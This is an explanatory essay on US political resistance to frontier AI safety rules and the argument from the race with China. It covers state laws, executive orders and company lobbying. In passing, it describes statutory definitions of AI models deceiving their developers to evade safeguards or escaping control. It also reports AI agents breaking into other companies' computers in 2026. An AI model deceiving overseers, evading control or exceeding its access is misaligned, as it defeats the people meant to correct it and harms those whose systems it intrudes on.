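# Political resistance to AI safety regulation in the United States and the argument from the race with China

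## What the dispute is about and who takes part

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers and governments to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed. President Donald Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

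The exchange was one episode in a longer argument about AI safety regulation, meaning legal duties on developers to guard against serious harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its makers' control. Since January 2025 the federal executive branch has mostly resisted such duties, arguing that they would slow American companies and let China take the lead. This "race argument" appears in presidential orders, congressional hearings and company lobbying. Its proponents rarely call for no rules at all. Trump told the same reporters that "we can put guardrails", and House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some, though WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as warning that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Much of the dispute is therefore about which rules to adopt and who should write them.

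### What a safety rule can require

Most of the disputed rules apply only to frontier models, which are among the most capable models at a given time. Ability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use computing power as a proxy. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), classes a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York and Illinois adopted the same threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the European Union's threshold is ten times lower, and that only a handful of models had passed the American one, with analysts expecting about 30 by 2027. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's legislators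 conceded in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need further legislation.

Publishing a safety plan is the lightest of the duties. Under the California law, a large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", post it on its website and comply with it. The plan must describe how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a "catastrophic risk", what it does at that point, how it protects the model's trained parameters from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.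 The company sets its own thresholds, but it breaks the law if it departs from its plan or makes a materially false statement about following it. Fines run up to $1 million per violation.

Incident reporting is more demanding, because developers must tell the state when something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours, which the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) identifies as one of the main differences between two otherwise similar laws. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards counts even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test and materially raises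 catastrophic risk. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's computers, hurt nobody, and not trigger a report. After several such break-ins in 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend a wider definition covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

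In an outside audit, someone other than the developer does the checking. Only Illinois has passed a law requiring such audits, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds no counterpart in California or New York. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an intermediate text of the bill, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted material, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, chiefly whether it has followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two California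 laws from September 2026 that regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to hire an auditor.

Pre-release testing means that government or outside experts examine a model before the public can use it. No American statute requires it. California requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer could lawfully report that none did. The existing testing is voluntary and runs through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body. Under agreements with developers, CAISI tests models for abilities that bear on national security, including cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the administration was considering compulsory testing, which Kevin Hassett, director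 of the National Economic Council, compared to the federal review of new drugs. Trump later ordered a voluntary scheme instead.

A licence is the heaviest duty, because the developer may not proceed until a regulator agrees. No state or federal statute requires a developer to obtain one before training or releasing a model. New York and Illinois have requirements that are similar in form. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. But this is closer to company registration than to drug approval, because the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the agency that receives it does not judge the model.

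The position in early December 2026 looks like this:

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Federal statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | None |
| Incident reports | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | None |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From January 2028 | None |
| Pre-release testing by government or outside experts | None | None | None | None; voluntary testing through CAISI |
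| Licence | None | None; registration from January 2027 | None; registration from January 2027 | None |

The Illinois date for incident reports comes from National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026); the engrossed bill set no separate date for them. Connecticut has a narrower law, which since October 2026 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks (Mondaq, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Legislation*, 2026). So California's statute is the only American law that currently binds frontier developers on safety plans and incidents.

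### What a president can do alone

An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed three days after taking office, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also told officials to identify agency actions under President Biden's AI order that stood in the way of that policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. But officials could act only within existing law and with money Congress had already provided. A later president can also revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

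The government is also a large customer, and a president can set terms for what it buys. A July 2025 order on "woke AI" in federal agencies, listed on the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, set such terms. Export controls go further, since they require a licence to send listed technology abroad, and the Commerce Department has wide discretion over who gets one. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress can narrow the department's discretion, and members of both parties were trying to do so at the end of the year.

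A president can use lawsuits and federal money against the states. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to look for federal grants they could withhold. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). DeSantis had a legal point, because a state statute stays in force until a court strikes it down or federal law displaces it.

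That displacement is called preemption, and in practice it needs Congress, because an agency can override state law only where a statute gives it the power. Broad preemption stops states from legislating on a subject at all, whether or not Congress replaces their laws. "Floor" preemption displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states may still set stricter rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for uniform national rules, arguing that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would damage America's position in the race. FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* reports both that request and the Senate's 99–1 rejection of an earlier attempt at preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

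Congress is also the only body that can impose lasting, nationwide safety duties on developers and attach penalties to them. A House draft of June 2026 would have done this. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have faced audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build models for three years. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in statute and $300 million over three years. Without such a law, CAISI depends on the goodwill of the administration and the companies. But the day after the remarks in Ireland, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", though he named no statute.

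### Who makes the argument

Donald Trump, who was President from 2017 to 2021, began a second term on 20 January 2025 with JD Vance as Vice President. Vance has made the race argument starkly. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes his warning that if America paused for safety's sake, Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China).

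David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, shaped much of the policy. He entered the White House in 2025 as special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency and was still Trump's top AI adviser that December. By September 2026 he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* called him the former "AI czar". Michael Kratsios has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy since 2025. Executive Order 14179 assigned the AI Action Plan jointly to Sacks, the national security adviser and the President's science assistant, a post Kratsios later held. Pete Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense in January 2025, has applied the same reasoning to weapons and military planning.

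Officials do not all say the same thing. Hassett called Amodei's proposed safeguards "pretty sensible moves" on the same day Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI, The Business Times reported in *'Whoever wins AI wins'*.

Politicians in both parties talk about a race with China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wants to "outrace" China rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. Many Democrats who talk this way conclude instead that good rules would help America lead. Politicians in Washington largely agree on wanting to stay ahead of China, but the race argument depends on the further claim that safety rules get in the way.

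Companies have made that further claim when it suited them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), collects the submissions that developers sent to the White House in March 2025. OpenAI warned that state rules could harm competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also endorsed American "dominance", while asking the government to build its capacity to assess powerful models. Some of the executives who wanted a slowdown in September 2026 had therefore helped to spread the language that Trump used to refuse one. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not join them and dismisses the dangers as overblown.

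The main response to the administration has come from three Democratic governors who signed safety laws: Newsom in California, Kathy Hochul in New York and JB Pritzker in Illinois. The Illinois bill passed the state House unanimously, with OpenAI's endorsement.

### The argument in three premises

Abiri, who opposes the race argument, describes the policy based on it as a bet that a country can win the race first and deal with the problems later, and argues that this bet makes sense only if three premises are all true.

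One premise of the race argument is that moving faster now will create a lasting lead that rivals cannot quickly erase or leapfrog. Supporters point to the billions of dollars that frontier data centres cost, the export controls that keep the best chips from China, and the expense to customers of leaving a platform they have built their business on.

Another assumption, which Abiri calls "low drag", is that safety rules slow developers considerably and that removing them would leave little to slow them. This requires licences, compulsory testing and disclosure to take enough time or money to matter in the race. Whether they do could easily differ from one duty to the next. Publishing a plan takes staff time and lawyers' fees, whereas a licence could keep a finished model off the market for as long as the regulator takes to decide, so a person can consistently accept the plan and reject the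 licence. The complaint about a patchwork is a special case because it concerns the number of differing rulebooks, so a single federal law would resolve it even if that law were strict.

The last premise is that reaching the frontier first brings security gains that exceed the new weaknesses that come with fast, lightly governed deployment. Hegseth came close to stating this when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend.

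Abiri states the conclusion in a strong form, in which each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. A defender could claim only that a particular rule harms security more than it helps. The premises also depend on one another, because someone who thinks a short lead could settle the contest does not need the lead to last very long. Abiri grants that giving up safety rules might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence or the power to set the world's standards.

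## 2017 to 2024: competition with China becomes an argument about AI rules

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan also set 2025 as the date for a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and methods of assessing safety, but the 2030 goal alarmed Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the fear of losing an AI race to 2017. In an early example, sponsored content in The Atlantic from the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. By 2018 such talk was common enough that *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that the rhetoric could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

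Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the fear of Chinese competition in an argument about rules when he testified before the Senate in April 2018. The Senate had called him because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg described Chinese technology companies as a strategic threat and said that if Washington restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He also accepted that companies should get special consent before using facial recognition, so he was disputing how strict a privacy rule should be. *US-China AI Race*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes how industry and national security figures used the same reasoning against antitrust and data privacy rules. Opponents of AI safety rules later used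 it too.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared to compete. According to Transformer, it recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. All four recommendations are compatible with wanting developers to test their models.

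The chip controls of October 2022 restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said officials already believed that AI would transform nearly everything and that computing power was central to leading in it, so they wanted to hold China back by more than one generation of chips. He called the approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. He also credited the first Trump administration with pioneering it by blocking China from buying the most advanced chip-printing machines.

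The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, so they were not a response to public excitement about chatbots. They restricted American chip companies' foreign sales without limiting what AI developers could build in the United States.

### Biden's order and the place of China in it

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It applied mainly to government agencies, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* notes, but it also put the first federal reporting duties on frontier developers. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make chemical,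 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

The duties themselves rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which a president can demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about:

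- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them from attack;
- who held the model's trained parameters, and how they secured them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and any steps taken in response.

Until the Commerce Department set a replacement threshold, the executive order's duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. State legislators later borrowed the 10^26 figure. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Developers did not need a licence to train or release a model. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

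Biden's officials saw the order as consistent with competing against China. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), an official said that the order had called for a national security memorandum to keep America's edge over rivals and build safeguards that would preserve public trust. Sullivan presented the memorandum at the National Defense University the next day. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he warned that the American lead was not guaranteed and that a rival with worse models could still win by putting them to use faster. He also wanted the most advanced systems tested before release, and argued that safety rules would speed up adoption because officials are slow to use systems they do not trust. He gave the example of the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster.

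The railway example works well for an agency deciding whether to adopt an unfamiliar tool. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that a licence would delay a finished model, though Sullivan was not proposing a licence.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) is the most quoted source on how far China drove these decisions. It reported that every private conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China, and that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead. Transformer repeats the line as evidence of the administration's thinking, but it is the columnists' paraphrase of people they did not name. Sullivan, whom they interviewed on the record, worried about the spread of lethal weapons, lost jobs and misinformation as well as about China. He also thought Trump should try to agree a global AI framework with Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader. At a briefing that month he said, "We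 have to stay ahead, and we have to shape the rules", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

The order's contents support Sullivan's version. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told The Cipher Brief (2024) that it covered subjects from healthcare to hiring to housing, with "some national security, but not a ton". Officials concerned only with China probably wouldn't have written such a broad order. The columnists' paraphrase fits the chip controls much better.

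American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan considers the agreement important but also "the lowest of low hanging fruit", and it still took a year to negotiate. A broader agreement on AI safety would probably take longer. In a 2025 interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the administration's policy as "compete like hell" while keeping the rivalry from becoming a conflict.

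### The argument turns against regulation

Four months before Biden signed the order, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had used the same fear of China to argue against AI safety regulation. He wrote in an essay that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". He argued that China's leaders see AI as a means of controlling their population and intend to spread that model abroad, and that the West can stop them only by having better technology in wider use. He concluded that American companies should build AI as fast as they can. Andreessen also objected that regulation could lead to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. He suspected that the large AI companies wanted this when they asked Washington to introduce licences.

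A person can hold either objection without the other. Someone who worries about capture could support rules that exempt small companies, and someone who worries about China might be content with a few large, protected American companies. Together, the objections gave investors in start-ups a reason to oppose almost any rule on developers. Andreessen later called his meetings with Biden officials "absolutely horrifying" and said he feared the officials would stifle start-ups and leave AI in the hands of a few big firms. Sullivan told Axios that his own conversation with Andreessen had been quite different. He remembered Andreessen arguing that a national security adviser should also care whether the world runs on American AI, which Sullivan thought was "very fair".

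In Congress the argument was already affecting which rules sounded reasonable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings produced 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses, most of whom represented the technology industry. Leach found that participants used shared stories about AI's future to support some forms of regulation and to cast others as anything from infeasible to anti-American. This is one scholar's interpretation, from a starting point very critical of the industry, and it cannot show that the testimony changed any senator's mind.

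The first big fight over an AI safety statute came in California. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. The bill went well beyond Biden's order, which mainly required reports.

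OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. Much of their case had nothing to do with China. They objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its harmful uses, and that it could make a developer liable for what other people did with its model. The liability concern was greatest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot control the copies. Legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled, but opponents thought the remaining liability would stop companies from publishing models.

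In a letter to Wiener in August 2024, OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It also argued that because frontier AI affects national security, the federal government should set the rules and protect America's lead. Supporters replied that the bill applied only to companies able to spend $100 million on a single model, and that the largest of these had already promised to run similar tests. Anthropic, which had obtained many of the amendments it requested, told Governor Newsom that the final bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

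Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, so it could burden harmless uses of large models, miss dangerous small ones and give the public a false sense of security. He did not cite China as a reason, and he wrote that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the race argument had won. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the requirement to publish a safety plan but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

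### Safety-minded authors who wanted America to win

Some of the most influential versions of the race argument came from people who took the dangers of AI very seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It forecast that AI would soon be able to do AI research, that progress would then speed up enormously, and that a lead of only months could be decisive. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China. But he also wanted America's lead to be large enough that it could slow down at the most dangerous point to check that its systems were under control, which a country only a few weeks ahead could not do without risking its lead.

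Dario Amodei made a related case that October in "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly while restricting rivals' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing with the coalition. Amodei credited the idea to a draft from the think tank RAND. He hoped the democracies could turn their lead in AI into "a durable advantage".

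*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) places Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's arguments under what it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, the first country to automate AI research pulls steadily further ahead of its rivals. It then uses its lead to build weapons and defences that leave them helpless, and can stop their AI programmes by threat or force. Both men preferred a settlement to an attack. Once it was clear that America would win, Aschenbrenner would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology.

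The doctrine assumes that whoever builds such a system can control it. If they can't, the country that builds it first will also be the first to have an accident. This is why other researchers who share the forecast of rapid progress want everyone to stop. Someone who accepts the doctrine can also support domestic safety rules, and Anthropic's position on SB 1047 shows that Amodei did not treat the two as opposites. Even so, the essays gave opponents of regulation a reason to think that a few months' delay could be irreversible, which Zuckerberg's testimony had not done.

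Sullivan accepted part of this view. He told The Cognitive Revolution that transformative AI might arrive within a couple of years, that policy had to allow for this, and that he wanted America to develop it first. But he rejected regime change in Beijing, which his interviewer took to be the end point of Amodei's plan. He said Washington had to deal with China's government as it was.

In November 2024 the idea received official backing when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Congress did not create the programme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the recommendation as a sign of how firmly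 the race narrative had taken hold. They think racing is dangerous because America might lose, set off a war or lose control of the technology, and they doubt that China was determined to race to superintelligence. The Manhattan Project was an odd model for opponents of regulation to welcome, because it was a secret government programme under military command.

### Who promoted the race

Critics have long suspected that companies talk about China because doing so benefits them. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most direct attempt to investigate this. It compares what executives, investors and officials said about China in testimony, essays, advertisements and policy papers with the policies and contracts that followed. The Transformer article, by one of the four, sets out much of the case.

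Military contractors provide the clearest examples of appeals to competition with China. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, has argued that either America or its adversaries will own AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was "an open secret" in Washington that mentioning China gets things done.

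Companies publicly promoted the race when they stood to gain from it, but their influence on policy is harder to establish. Pentagon budgets might have risen anyway because the technology was improving so quickly, and the fact that contracts followed speeches does not show that the speeches caused them. Companies' interests also differed. The chip controls, which the study counts as part of the agenda that the race narrative served, cost Nvidia sales in China. Officials also had their own reasons for alarm. Sullivan cites China's large military build-up and the discovery of Chinese malware in American infrastructure, which threatened water, power and pipelines. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks, attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy commentators who came to see AI as a security matter.

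Motives are even harder to judge. Transformer points out that Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays, and that it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy companies, chips and data centres. Both a cynic and someone who sincerely believed his forecast would invest this way. The article acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

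Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hashim have positions and connections of their own. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, and Hashim edits Transformer. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation is part of the story too. It funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the research bodies that the article describes as shaping Biden's China policy, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The article is critical of several organisations that Transformer's funder supported, which makes it hard to dismiss as a defence of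 the funder's interests.

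## January to July 2025: federal policy turns from safety to dominance

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration, without giving a reason related to AI. The order was one of 78 documents he cancelled with a single signature. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) justifies cancelling them all with complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy.

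The repeal of Biden's order changed less for developers than headlines suggested. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to carry out the order's reporting requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* notes that the department never finalized the rule. Trump froze the draft along with every other unfinished regulation. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* correctly reported that the duty to submit test results ended the day Trump rescinded the order, but by then Commerce had collected only some information and had no permanent reporting system. The government mainly gave up a plan to require companies to report what they were building, rather than rely on them to volunteer it.

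The government's testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, survived because the Commerce Department had set it up under older powers. In June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name but keeping the voluntary testing agreements with developers.

Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. Biden's officials had also wanted a large lead over China, but the new order made "global AI dominance" the standard for judging everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) required agencies that could not withdraw a conflicting rule at once to grant whatever exemptions they lawfully could in the meantime. A safety measure that did not reduce competitiveness could survive the review, but the order did not require agencies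 to weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks. It mentions neither China nor any danger from AI.

The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The new versions, issued in April, replaced Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single "high-impact" category. The duties again changed less than the wording, as agencies still had to test such systems before using them and assess their likely effects.

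Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told IAPP that the revocation would embolden companies to pause safety work. He said the industry's claim that it could govern itself voluntarily was now "a live experiment".

### DeepSeek's R1

On the day of the inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Few Americans noticed at first. By the following weekend, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says DeepSeek's AI should be 'wake-up call' for US industry* (2025), and on Monday 27 January American shares lost more than $1 trillion.

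Investors were reacting to the low cost at which a Chinese company had come close to the best American models. Quartz reported that DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million to train its December 2024 model, on which it later built R1, using Nvidia chips weaker than those American companies used. The figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

David Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The inference is weak, because the order had required developers to submit reports but not to obtain licences, and American companies had built the models that DeepSeek was chasing while the order was in force. Sacks was also wrong to imply that Chinese developers worked without rules. As Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service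 DeepSeek*, China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies, although these dealt largely with what chatbots may tell the public.

Most other people read R1 as a lesson about chip export controls, but they disagreed about what it showed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the controls had become "even more existentially important". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might instead be speeding China's progress, because scarcity had pushed its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Meyer that it was too early to know. He said the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15% and might need another year or two to have a substantial effect.

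R1 was good evidence that the American lead was shorter than many people had thought, but almost no evidence that safety rules had shortened it. It also raised doubts about whether moving faster would produce a lasting lead. Robert Trager of Oxford University said that if a "fast follower" can capture much of the gain, spending ten times as much to be first may not be worth it, though he thought nobody yet knew whether that was so. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" but said in the same speech that it was a positive development, because American companies could make the same savings.

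### Vance in Paris

JD Vance gave the administration's fullest case against safety rules on 11 February 2025 in Paris, at an international AI summit whose series had begun in Britain in 2023 as a summit on AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that such conferences tended to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse". He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

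Vance treated caution as timidity and avoided discussing what people were cautious about, such as whether an American model might help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. He also did not explain why a country could not build power stations and test models at the same time. His argument was stronger against his hosts, since several European governments had written elaborate rules for digital technology while, as he complained, driving reliable power off their grids.

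Vance's evidence on the cost of rules also came from Europe. He cited the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle online content, and the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. He said that small firms face endless compliance costs under the GDPR and that some simply block European users. This is a fair warning about broad rules that apply to companies of every size, but it is less relevant to American frontier safety bills, whose high thresholds would exclude start-ups and "the grad students" he promised to protect.

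Vance also repeated Andreessen's complaint about regulatory capture. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should check whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. He had some grounds for suspicion, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed California's SB 1047. Large companies can profit from weak rules as well as strict ones, so Vance's check should apply to requests for deregulation too.

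Vance presented authoritarian technology as the alternative to American AI. He warned that buying subsidised equipment from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named no country in that passage, but his examples of surveillance cameras and 5G equipment suggested he meant China. His argument about whose products to buy supports promoting American exports and protecting American chips from theft, both of which he promised to do. It is not a reason to leave American models untested, and a foreign government worried about hidden access might well prefer a supplier whose products outsiders had examined.

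Supporters saw Vance's speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new products without first asking a regulator, and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it in those terms. The principle has a serious argument behind it, since nobody can count the useful products that a premature rule prevents. Vance also conceded that not "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

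The speech changed no law. More than 60 nations, including China, signed a joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

### What three companies asked for

Order 14179 had given officials 180 days to write an AI action plan, and the White House invited comments and received more than 10,000. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sent theirs in March. All three accepted that America had to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about what that implied for policy.

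OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and warned that the American lead was narrow. It had counted 781 state bills so far that year, and wanted the federal government to shield developers from state legislation if they voluntarily cooperated with federal agencies on security. It also argued that American companies would lose the race unless the law let them train on copyrighted work without permission, because Chinese developers would train on whatever they liked. The New York Times and several groups of authors were already suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission.

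Google also asked for copyright exceptions and for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. It opposed making developers liable for what their customers did. It also opposed broad disclosure duties, arguing that they could expose trade secrets and show adversaries how to bypass a model's safeguards. The objection to disclosure is a more careful version of the race argument because it identifies a particular rule and how it might help a rival. A legislature could address this concern by letting companies redact what they publish and show the full version to the government.

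Anthropic predicted that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, and concluded that the government needed to do more testing. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop tests for national security risks, and examine both foreign and American models. It reported, for example, that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not ask for a law requiring developers to submit their models, or ask Congress to override the states.

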